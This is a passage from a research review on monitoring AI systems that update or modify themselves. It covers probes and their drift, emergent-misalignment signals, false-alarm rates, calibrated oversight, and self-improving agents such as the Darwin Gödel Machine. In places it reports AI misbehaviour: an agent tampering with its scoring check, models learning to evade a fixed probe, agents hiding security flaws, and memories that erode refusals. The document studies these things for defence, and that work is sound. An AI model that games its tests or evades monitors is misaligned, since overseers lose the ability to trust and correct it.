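Here, n is the number of training examples, and β controls how far the random steps stray. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the result as the typical rise in loss under likely disturbances, and also defines versions of it for parts of a network.

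Each random step needs a calculation much like a training step, and every checkpoint needs a new series of random steps. For illustration, if each estimate took 1,000 random steps and the monitor made an estimate after every 100 training steps, monitoring would take about ten times as much computation as training. A monitor for a large model would probably have to make estimates rarely or measure only parts of the network.

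### Stages of development

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
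|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows another |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | It formed previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | It formed induction heads |

A *head* is a component that moves information between positions in a text. A previous-token head records which token came just before each position. An *induction head* uses that record to continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs" appears again after "Mrs Dalloway", the induction head finds the first "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. As these heads formed, the model became better at using earlier text to predict what came next.

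Hoogland and colleagues found no notable change in a fifth stage. Training divided into similar stages when they used other random starting points, and when they trained a second, even smaller model on a mathematical task. The coefficient fell during the language model's third stage, so a monitor that looked only for growing complexity would have misread that stage.

In the experiment, one internal change also came before a change in behaviour. In the second stage, the heads that would later do induction began to exchange information, before anything measurable had changed in the model's outputs or in which positions its heads attended to. But Hoogland and colleagues could recognise this as preparation for induction because they already knew about induction heads and could see which ones eventually formed. A monitor watching for an unfamiliar ability would not know which heads to examine.

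The coefficient avoids that problem because it requires no theory of what the model is learning, but it has only worked in hindsight. To find where a curve levels off, researchers have to smooth it and see what comes next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they have so far matched transitions to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large-scale changes to show up, so an update that made a model slightly more willing to deceive might not register.

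### Sudden misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, is a more worrying kind of transition. Turner and colleagues (2025) found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and an internal sign of it, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026).

The sign is a turn in the path of the weights. Let v(t) be the weights that fine-tuning has added by step t. The method takes the cosine similarity between two differences:

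v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

If training keeps moving in a straight line, the two vectors being compared point in opposite directions and their similarity is −1. If it doubles back, the similarity is +1. A spike means training has changed direction. The calculation uses the weights from five steps after t, so even a perfect version of this signal would arrive slightly late.

Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, training it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase but none in the other two, and conclude that such signals do not consistently track misaligned behaviour. They also found that the model's apparently rapid recovery on safe advice was largely due to the safe answers being longer. They tested only one model, so their results don't rule out a useful signal in others, but they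 show how easily a feature of the training data can look like a transition.

The way misalignment is measured may partly explain the jump in behaviour. In these experiments, an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and is reasonably coherent. If a model's typical score fell steadily from 60 to 20, the misalignment rate could stay near zero for most of the decline and then rise sharply.

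### Did any signal come first?

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for an early warning in language models. The researchers chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Before fine-tuning, they gave the model instructions that encouraged or discouraged each trait, and used the difference between its average activations under the two kinds of instruction as that trait's direction.

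Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had moved along each of seven directions. A separate program, trained on earlier fine-tuning runs, converted these measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

The test used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three training datasets that had not been used to develop the monitor. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the first alarm came at or before the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the 6% threshold.

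"At or before" combines early warnings with alarms at the same checkpoint, which give no advance notice. Those alarms may still save work, since the monitor reads activations and doesn't need the model to write answers or another model to grade them. The monitor is also more informative than the amount of change alone. Two fine-tuned Llama models had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. All seven of the monitor's measurements together could distinguish them.

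When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using low-rank fine-tuning, the overall drift reached its full size within ten steps. A monitor can then detect that the model has changed, but it can't tell from the size of the drift how far misalignment has progressed.

Ordinary tests can sometimes give a warning too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code and saved a checkpoint every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before broader misalignment appeared. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, also found that scores on a test for insecure code rose above their normal level slightly before scores on the broader measures did. A developer who knew the narrow task could stop training early, but a system that picks its own training data might not tell anyone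 which task to watch.

A model's internals can change before its behaviour does, and in a few experiments, including those with WeightWatch, a detector caught the internal changes in time. Nobody has shown that a detector can do this for a kind of change its designers had not anticipated.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a more ambitious idea. It would check whether a model produced an output in the usual way. For example, a coding agent's program normally passes every test because it works, but the agent could get the same result by editing the tests. The detector would learn which internal processes normally lead to a passing result and raise an alarm when a different one did. It would not need examples of cheating, or even a list of ways to cheat.

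If this idea worked, it would address both reward hacking and deception by a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. But a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in an overview of its research programme that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. Some colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why models perform well in the first place. This is one person's account of one organisation, and other groups may be further along with experiments.

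The main difficulty is defining "the usual way". MIST and WeightWatch define it statistically, by recording a range of normal values and flagging anything outside it. That catches unusual activations whether or not they matter. Mechanistic anomaly detection would have to distinguish a model that is answering a new question from one that is answering for a new reason. Self-modification makes this harder, because an agent can change its internal process harmlessly, for example by finding a better way to write programs.

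ARC's broader plan is to watch training and note each new structure as it forms in the weights. The researcher argues that this may be necessary because most cryptographers expect that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only what the program does. If the same is possible for a model's weights, inspecting the finished model could fail however good the tools are. A monitor that compared only the checkpoints before and after an update could then miss what a record of the training in between would have revealed.

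This work is also at an early stage. One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than testing it on random inputs. The guarantee holds on average across networks with different weights, for inputs drawn from a bell curve, so it doesn't cover a trained language model answering real questions.

### Most alarms may be false

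Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if harmful updates are rare. Suppose a system makes 1,000 updates, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful updates but wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. On average, it flags 9 harmful updates and 49.5 of the 990 benign ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

In general, if π is the share of updates that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate:

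share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to measured rates, still assuming 10 harmful updates in 1,000.

| Detector | Detection | False positives | True alarms | False alarms | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Seven-trait monitor | 98.2% | 2.0% | 9.8 | 19.8 | 33% |
| MIST, after an extra clean update | 92.8% | 15% | 9.3 | 148.5 | 6% |

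In the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous, so about 98% of alarms were real. If only 1% of updates were harmful, the same error rates would make two in three alarms false.

MIST raised no false alarms on 40 clean models after a single update, but this is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. A detector with a 7% false-positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 40 clean models, and it would raise about 70 in 1,000 clean updates. If 1% of updates warrant an alarm and the detector catches 90% of them, its false-positive rate must be no more than about 0.9% for at least half of its alarms to be real. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 330 clean updates without a false alarm.

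The share of updates that are harmful matters just as much, and it is unknown for a system that modifies itself. If 100 of the 1,000 updates were harmful, the detector in the example would raise 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be true.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the developer runs every flagged update through another detector with the same error rates, and the two detectors' errors are independent. On average, 8.1 harmful updates and 2.5 benign ones remain flagged, so 77% of the remaining alarms are real, but the developer misses almost two harmful updates instead of one. Two detectors that both read activations are unlikely to be independent, though. For example, both might raise a false alarm if a system switched from training on computer code to training on legal documents.

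## Does a monitor built for one version of a model still work on the next?

A detector's measured error rates apply to the model version used in the test. After an update, the same detector may work as well as before, or it may start missing things without any outward sign. Most of the evidence concerns probes, which are simple, take little compute to train and are already in commercial use. This evidence comes from models that developers updated, not from systems that modified themselves.

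### How an update can break a probe

To build a probe, a developer collects a few hundred examples labelled for some property, such as harmful and harmless requests. They run each example through the model and record its activations x at one layer. They then fit a list of weights w and an offset b, so that harmful requests tend to get a high score and harmless ones a low score:

score(x) = w · x + b

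The probe makes a decision by comparing the score with a threshold. The score depends only on how far the activations extend along w, so the probe cannot detect changes perpendicular to w.

Suppose harmful requests score 1 on average, harmless ones score −1, and the threshold is 0. If an update rotates the direction that separates the two groups by an angle θ, the gap between their average scores shrinks from 2 to 2cos θ, assuming the groups stay equally far apart along the new direction. The gap is 1.73 after a rotation of 30° and 0 after a rotation of 90°.

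An update can also shift all the activations together. If every score rises by 1.5, harmless requests average 0.5 and most of them trigger an alarm. The probe still ranks requests in the same order, so its AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, stays the same.

Or the model may begin to compute the property in another layer, or at another point in the text, where the probe isn't looking.

### Old probes on new models

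The most direct test of this is in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained a probe to recognise harmful requests on each of four base models, which had not yet learned to act as chatbots. The 450 training prompts were harmful and harmless requests that used the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's own chat version of the model and to a reasoning model made by *distillation*, which here meant fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

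| Base model | AUROC on base model | On distilled model | Rotation | On chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8% | 87.5% | 34.9° | 87.2% | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8% | 89.7% | 35.1° | 92.5% | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.9% | 90.3% | 31.2° | 92.6% | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.1% | 94.2% | 30.5° | 93.8% | 17.1° |

The old probes ranked requests about as well on the new models as on the old ones. New probes trained on each successor did only 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points better. The size of the rotation didn't predict how well a probe would transfer. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation achieved by new probes, whereas the cosine formula predicts 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How",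 rotated by similar amounts, so a large angle isn't a sign that an update has affected safety in particular.

The thresholds transferred less well. On a second collection of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. With the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although their AUROC on that collection changed by less than five points. A developer who tracked only AUROC would not have noticed the extra false alarms.

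The probes may also have kept working partly because they react to wording, which an update to the model doesn't change. On the second collection, a classifier given only the text of the prompts had an AUROC of 64.0%, while the probes scored between 66.9% and 84.0% on the base models. On the original prompts, where the wording is less predictive, the probes scored 15 to 20 points higher than a text-only classifier.

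Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning, because the available ones had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. A probe would very likely still work after updates that small, but this is little evidence of whether it would still work after the much longer reinforcement learning that large companies use.

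Probes can also keep working through a lot of ordinary training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. A probe from step 400,000 in the training of Apertus-8B still had an AUROC of 74% at the final checkpoint, more than two million steps later. The paper concludes that the relationship between activations and correct answers is a property of the architecture, not of particular weights. That conclusion is too strong, because each checkpoint inherits its weights from the one before. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which directions for detecting hidden backdoors worked across models with different hidden goals, but only if the models shared a base model. This suggests that whether a probe transfers depends more on the models being trained from the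 same weights than on their having the same architecture.

How well a probe works on a new version also depends on the position at which it reads the activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship from base models to their fully trained versions. It measured performance by d′, the distance between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. At the positions of the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. If the scores follow bell curves, a loss of that size would lower the AUROC of a probe with a d′ of 2 from about 92% to 90%. The probes were less reliable at the position where the model forms its answer. Even probes trained afresh on the new version detected authorship less well there in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts. So after an update, a probe on the text might correctly show that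 a model still recognises a dangerous request, even though the update has changed what the model does with that knowledge.

Sparse dictionaries, the lists of features that sparse autoencoders learn, show a similar pattern. Tsatsos summarises work by Kissane and colleagues (2024), who replaced a chat model's activations with a dictionary's approximation of them. A dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The base dictionary worked poorly for an early Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that old features stay relevant in chat models but become active in different situations. An old dictionary can therefore reconstruct the new activations well even though its descriptions of the features are out of date.

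A developer can check for all this by keeping a set of labelled examples and scoring them again after every update. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets up such a check for "probe drift". It fits probes on 1,600 true and false statements, keeps only the probes with an AUROC of at least 95% on their training data, and applies them unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the model. This kind of check takes little compute, but it covers only properties that someone has labelled examples for.

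### Probes in production

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect people trying to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Using a language model to judge whether each request is harmful is expensive. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because they use activations that Gemini computes anyway.

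Combining the probe with a language model in a *cascade* gave the best results. The system allows requests with very low probe scores, acts against those with very high scores, and sends the rest to the language model. The probe handled about 92% of requests without the language model, and the combination made fewer errors than either one alone.

The main difficulty was a change in the inputs, not in the model. Probes trained on short requests failed on long ones. Suppose one token in a text of 1,000 scores 10 because it is part of an attack, and the rest score −1 each. The average is about −0.99, which hides the attack, but the maximum is still 10. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring parts of a text, which helped with long inputs. These probes still did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

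The same problem could affect an agent whose weights never change. If an agent keeps adding lessons to its own prompt, its inputs become longer and different from those the probe was trained on.

An update can also make a cascade's two thresholds wrong. Suppose the cascade sends requests that the probe scores between −2 and 2 to the language model, and an update lowers every score by 1. A request that used to score −1.5 and go to the language model now scores −2.5, so the system allows it. The language model can't catch this mistake because it never receives the request. An operator could guard against this by also sending the language model a random sample of the requests that the probe clears.

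A monitor's rules can go out of date in the same way. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* notes that when a lab replaces the model behind its coding agents, the monitor keeps grading the new model against the old one until someone updates the monitor's rules.

### Signals that may disappear

Refitting a probe is easy as long as the model still contains a signal for it to detect. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how whole types of signal could become less useful. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight might degrade.

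Some researchers consider the chain of thought the most informative signal at present, because current models do much of their complicated reasoning in readable text. A model that can solve harder problems without writing anything down needs that text less, and some proposed architectures would move all of the reasoning into the model's internal state.

Agents' memories are readable for a similar reason. A person can read the date-format lesson from the beginning of this report and see what the agent will do differently. If the agent stored the lesson as a vector instead, a monitor would have to decode it, and might have to relearn how whenever the agent changed the vector format.

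Future systems may also update their weights between sessions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, that learns from every suggestion its users accept, reject or correct. After six months, its weights differ from the ones evaluators tested. The developer never decides to release a new version, so there is no obvious time to recheck the probes.

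Behavioural tests become less reliable when a model can recognise them and behave differently, and AISI reports that this already threatens some audits. It could also distort comparisons between versions, because an update that makes a model better at recognising tests may raise its safety scores even if its behaviour elsewhere stays the same or gets worse.

AISI hopes internal signals can serve as a backstop, but only simple tools such as probes are in use outside research. In a post about the report, Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether this makes it harder to train new probes afterwards. The studies of old probes on new models don't answer these questions, because they involve little or no reinforcement learning of that kind.

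The report rates these problems by likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. The highest severity means the problem would substantially compromise a signal and leave no clear fallback. The ratings are informed judgements rather than measured frequencies, and they don't cover the period after full automation, when systems would have the most control over their successors.

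The experts disagreed on several points that affect how much a monitor can do. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists some of them:

- whether architectures that reason without text will replace current ones
- whether watching and blocking an agent's actions will be enough to prevent harm
- whether traps designed to tempt a model into misbehaving show anything about its ordinary behaviour
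- whether a model trained to be honest about itself will stay honest in real use

Taylor thinks current oversight usually catches AI systems that deliberately do something bad, but often misses problems the model itself is unaware of, such as an isolated backdoor. UK AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on, so some of them could weaken unnoticed.

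### When training selects against a signal

A signal can also lose its value because people act on it. Suppose an agent earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests, and loses 2 points when a probe detects cheating. Honest programs pass 60% of the time, so honesty earns 0.6 points on average. Cheating always passes, but earns −1 if the probe detects it and 1 if it doesn't. Training will steer the agent away from detectable cheating, as intended, but undetected cheating earns the most points. The probe's alarms would stop whether the agent became honest or learned to evade it.

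This can happen even if the probe plays no part in the reward. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 updates are harmful and a detector catches 90% of those. If the developer rejects every update that the detector flags, nine harmful updates are removed, but the tenth, which the detector cannot detect, remains. Later versions inherit it, and running the same detector on them may well find nothing.

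*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests the effects of using a probe's scores as the training signal. For the harmfulness experiments, the researchers used two models that usually complied with dangerous requests. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored its activations, and training adjusted the model to lower the score. A second term in the training objective limited changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

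When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to evade it. The penalty fell to zero, but their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers instead updated the probe after every change to the model, by running the same labelled examples through the new version and refitting the probe. A similar experiment on a third model raised its honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

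The finished models also still contained information about harmfulness and dishonesty that new probes could detect, even when they had evaded a fixed probe. New probes trained on these models had an AUROC of 85% to 90% for harmfulness, compared with 88% to 89% before training, and 98% to 99% for dishonesty, compared with 99%.

The paper describes a dispute about this kind of training. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on the tools used to inspect a model "the most forbidden technique", because the model may learn to defeat those tools. Neel Nanda, one of the Gemini probe researchers, argued in 2026 that both the benefits and the risks deserve research. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that such training must ruin the signal, but it doesn't show that the practice is safe in general. The final check used labelled examples similar to those used to train the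 probes, so it shows that the models still distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but not that a probe would catch a model deceiving someone in an unfamiliar situation.

The models also satisfied the updated probes in unexpected ways. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for delicious. Others produced broken text. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers from the selected models.

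Like the learning critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, the updated probe needs someone to control every step of training. That may not be possible with a system that changes itself, and the system could also learn from which of its updates people accept. Rejecting one version a month does little to weaken the signal a probe relies on. But a system that proposes hundreds of updates a day, and receives the result each time, has many chances to find one that passes.

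Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative and fragile signals out of training and using them only as an independent check. A self-modifying system would undo this precaution if it could see the results of the check and used them to choose its updates.

### Recalibrating while the system runs

Another way to deal with an unreliable monitor is to adjust how much weight its warnings carry. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that makes this adjustment after every action.

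At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score, U. One option is always a cautious fallback, a₀, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. Weaker overseers score every option, and the method adds up how much each overseer's score for an action a differs from its score for the fallback:

Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The overseers don't have to agree on which action is best, since any difference from the fallback counts as a penalty. The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ is the weight given to the overseers. After each action, λ changes according to the loss, which is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't:

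λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, one harmful action raises λ by 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Each safe action lowers it by 0.05, so nine safe actions offset one harmful action.

Suppose an agent keeps proposing a harmful action with a utility of 1.0 and a penalty of 1.5, and the fallback has a utility of 0.3. The system chooses the harmful action while λ is below about 0.47. If λ starts at 0, the first two actions are harmful and raise it to 0.90. The system then chooses the fallback nine times, which lowers λ to 0.45, and the next action is harmful again. The agent causes harm 11 times in the first 100 steps and once in every ten steps after that. The rule keeps harm close to the target but never permanently blocks this action.

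The method has a guarantee. If λ̄ is the weight at which the fallback always wins, and λ₀ is the starting weight, then after n actions:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

In the example, the limit after 100 actions is 11.9%, slightly above the actual 11%. The guarantee doesn't require the future to resemble the past, which is useful for a system that keeps changing. The method can also compensate for a monitor that gets worse. If an update halves the penalty for the harmful action to 0.75, the agent causes one extra harm, the weight λ rises further, and the rate returns to one in ten. But the higher weight also blocks more useful actions. If the overseers can no longer tell the harmful action from the fallback, the penalty is 0 and no weight is high enough to block the harmful action.

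The paper tests the method on 300 real programming problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time it was secretly instructed to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution, and the least thorough solution served as the fallback. In a second test, an agent played a text-based game that recorded ethical violations. The table gives the results for a target of 10%.

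| Test | Measure | Always the fallback | Calibrated, 10% target | No oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Solutions with a hidden flaw | 0% | 9.7% | 55.0% |
| Programming | Problems solved | 12.0% | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Game | Ethical violations | 0% | 10.9% | 21.5% |
| Game | Reward | 35.0 | 49.0 | 54.0 |

Harm rates were close to the target in both tests. In the game, the agent kept most of its reward, but in programming it solved little more than half as many problems as it did without oversight. In another trial, the share of sabotaged solutions jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The harm rate stayed within about two points of the target, while a rival method based on majority votes well exceeded it. This trial is the closest the tests come to a system that suddenly changes, although the agent was following instructions and had not modified itself.

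The guarantee depends on someone observing the harms. In the programming test, the researchers knew which solutions contained flaws because they had asked for them. In real use, a hidden flaw might go unnoticed for months, and the rule would treat the action as safe and become less strict. If people notice only half of all harms, keeping the observed rate at 10% allows a true rate of 20%. The paper covers delayed and noisy reports, but its main result for noise assumes the errors average out, whereas missed harms all push λ in the same direction. A system that gets better at hiding harm would therefore lower the weight given to its overseers. The paper describes the method as poorly suited to rare catastrophes, because even one may be too many.

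The fallback also has to stay safe. When a system proposes changes to itself, the natural fallback is to keep the current version, but that is safe only if no earlier update has already done damage. In the programming test, the agent itself wrote the fallback solution, which was safe because the researchers never asked for a flaw in it. A system that had developed harmful goals of its own might put flaws in every solution it wrote, including the fallback.

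Self-modification could also lead the agent to inflate its utility scores, which the method lets it supply itself. In the example with a penalty of 1.5, claiming a utility of 2.0 instead of 1.0 for the harmful action would raise the weight needed to stop it from about 0.47 to 1.13. If the agent kept raising its claims without limit, no fixed λ̄ would exist and the guarantee would no longer hold. The programming test avoided this by basing utility on the number of steps the agent had been allowed to take, which the agent couldn't alter.

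## How can changes to an agent's code, memory and tools be monitored?

Evidence on changes to code, memory and tools is more direct than evidence on weights, because some of it comes from agents that modified themselves. A monitor can read most of these changes, but it often can't tell from the text how the agent will behave.

### One cycle of self-modification

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes a change and then tests it, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it makes a change. The DGM's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same throughout. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

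Each cycle produces one new agent:

1. A fixed program selects a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can select any of them.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature, such as a tool that replaces one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates the new agent.
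4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. The archive keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. A monitor therefore can't ignore a flawed version that seems unlikely to be developed further, because that version may become a parent many cycles later. If the monitor finds a flaw in a version, it also has to check all of that version's descendants.

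The DGM keeps most of the records this would require:

| Step | Record | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Select a parent | Family tree of versions | Which versions may have inherited a flaw |
| Propose a feature | Test logs and written proposal | Whether the feature addresses a problem in the logs |
| Edit the code | List of changed lines | Whether the code does anything the proposal leaves out |
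| Test the new agent | Transcripts and scores | Whether the agent solved the tasks as intended |
| Keep or discard it | Archived code | How an old version behaves if someone runs it again |

The tests, like the records, need protection from the agent. In a separate experiment with the DGM, one agent achieved a perfect score by interfering with the check used to score it. Zhang and colleagues report no sign of harmful behaviour in the main experiments, but those experiments tested programming skill, not safety.

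Later systems follow this structure less strictly. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) can edit the procedure it uses to improve itself, so a monitor also has to review edits to that procedure, even though those edits may have no visible effect on the current version. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes two other designs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to build on using a measure of whole branches of the family tree, so an agent's own score may not explain why the system chose it. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, which may leave no time to test a change before using it.

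### When the weights change too

In *SIA*, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, oversees the agent's improvement. It reads the agent's code, scores and a full transcript of its work, including every prompt, response and tool call. It then either rewrites the agent's scaffold or starts a round of reinforcement learning on the agent's model, gpt-oss-120b.

When an agent rewrites its scaffold, a monitor can read the new code and a written report on what went wrong and what should change. A weight update produces neither, so the monitor has to examine the model's internals or the agent's later work to find out what the model learned.

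One task was to clean up noisy measurements of gene activity. Rewriting the scaffold improved the score from 0.048 to 0.241, where it levelled off. After the first weight update, the agent's programs began rounding their estimates to whole, non-negative numbers, which no earlier version had done. The score eventually reached 0.289. A monitor could have found the rounding step in the agent's programs, but not in its scaffold. The rounding was sensible, but a harmful behaviour could appear in the same way.

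Both kinds of update also optimise the same score. The paper warns that a scaffold and a model could adapt to each other and to that score, and then perform badly when either changes. It reports no safety tests.

### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that has unintended and harmful results. They tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which an agent carries out its steps). None of the agents was meant to become less safe.

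Two of the experiments used requests for harmful code, before and after the agent had improved itself on ordinary programming tasks:

| What changed | Model | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, over 3 rounds | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

In the memory experiment, the agent summarised strategies from its past work and read them before each new request. Any long block of programming advice, regardless of its content, might have made it refuse less often. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

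Safety can decline gradually or abruptly. Shao and colleagues had two 7-billion-parameter models train themselves on coding problems for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. Their safety scores trended downward. A customer-service agent that learned through memory behaved stably for 50 rounds, then abruptly got worse by round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

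Occasional tests can catch a gradual decline, but a single new memory can change an agent's behaviour between tests. The customer-service test used only ten requests each time. If a new habit affected one request in ten, the test would miss it about 35% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories themselves. In one case, a medical agent whose memories favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. None of the seven models tested behaved unsafely without the memories. The experiment shows that misleading memories can cause unsafe behaviour, but not how often agents would form such memories on their own.

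The tool experiments are the most relevant to code review. In each of 25 cases, an agent first worked on a harmless task for which it might create a tool, then on a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, the agent behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. In slightly over half of the failures, the tool itself was vulnerable. In the rest, the tool was secure but the agent left out a necessary check when using it, so a monitor that reviewed only the tool's code would have found nothing wrong.

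### How harmless changes combine

The workflow that reduced refusals to 5.6% looked innocuous, since it asked the model for three answers and then had it choose the best. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could lead the model to pick a detailed harmful program over a harmless simulation.

Suppose an agent arrives at this workflow through two updates. The first adds a step that chooses the most detailed answer, but there is only one answer to choose from, so the agent behaves exactly as before. The second raises the number of answers from one to three. This change would have no effect on refusals in the original agent either, because that agent always uses its first answer.

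With both updates, the agent refuses only if all three answers are refusals. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and its answers are independent, all three will be refusals 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%, although the match may be partly luck, since three answers to the same request are unlikely to be independent. The update that did the damage changed a single number, and a reviewer who considered each update separately would have approved both.

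Some of the DGM's agents developed the same kind of workflow, making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them. This workflow improved their programming scores, but the DGM's tests don't show whether it also affected refusals.

The effect of a readable change also depends on the model that runs it. Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's best scaffold with different models, keeping the code the same. It solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% with o3-mini.

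### A shortcut in the agent's memory

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, looked more closely at what agents write in their memories. They tested GPT-5-mini agents on three benchmarks with a total of 1,989 website tasks. One memory method saved step-by-step workflows from successful tasks, while the other, ReasoningBank, saved more general insights from both successes and failures.

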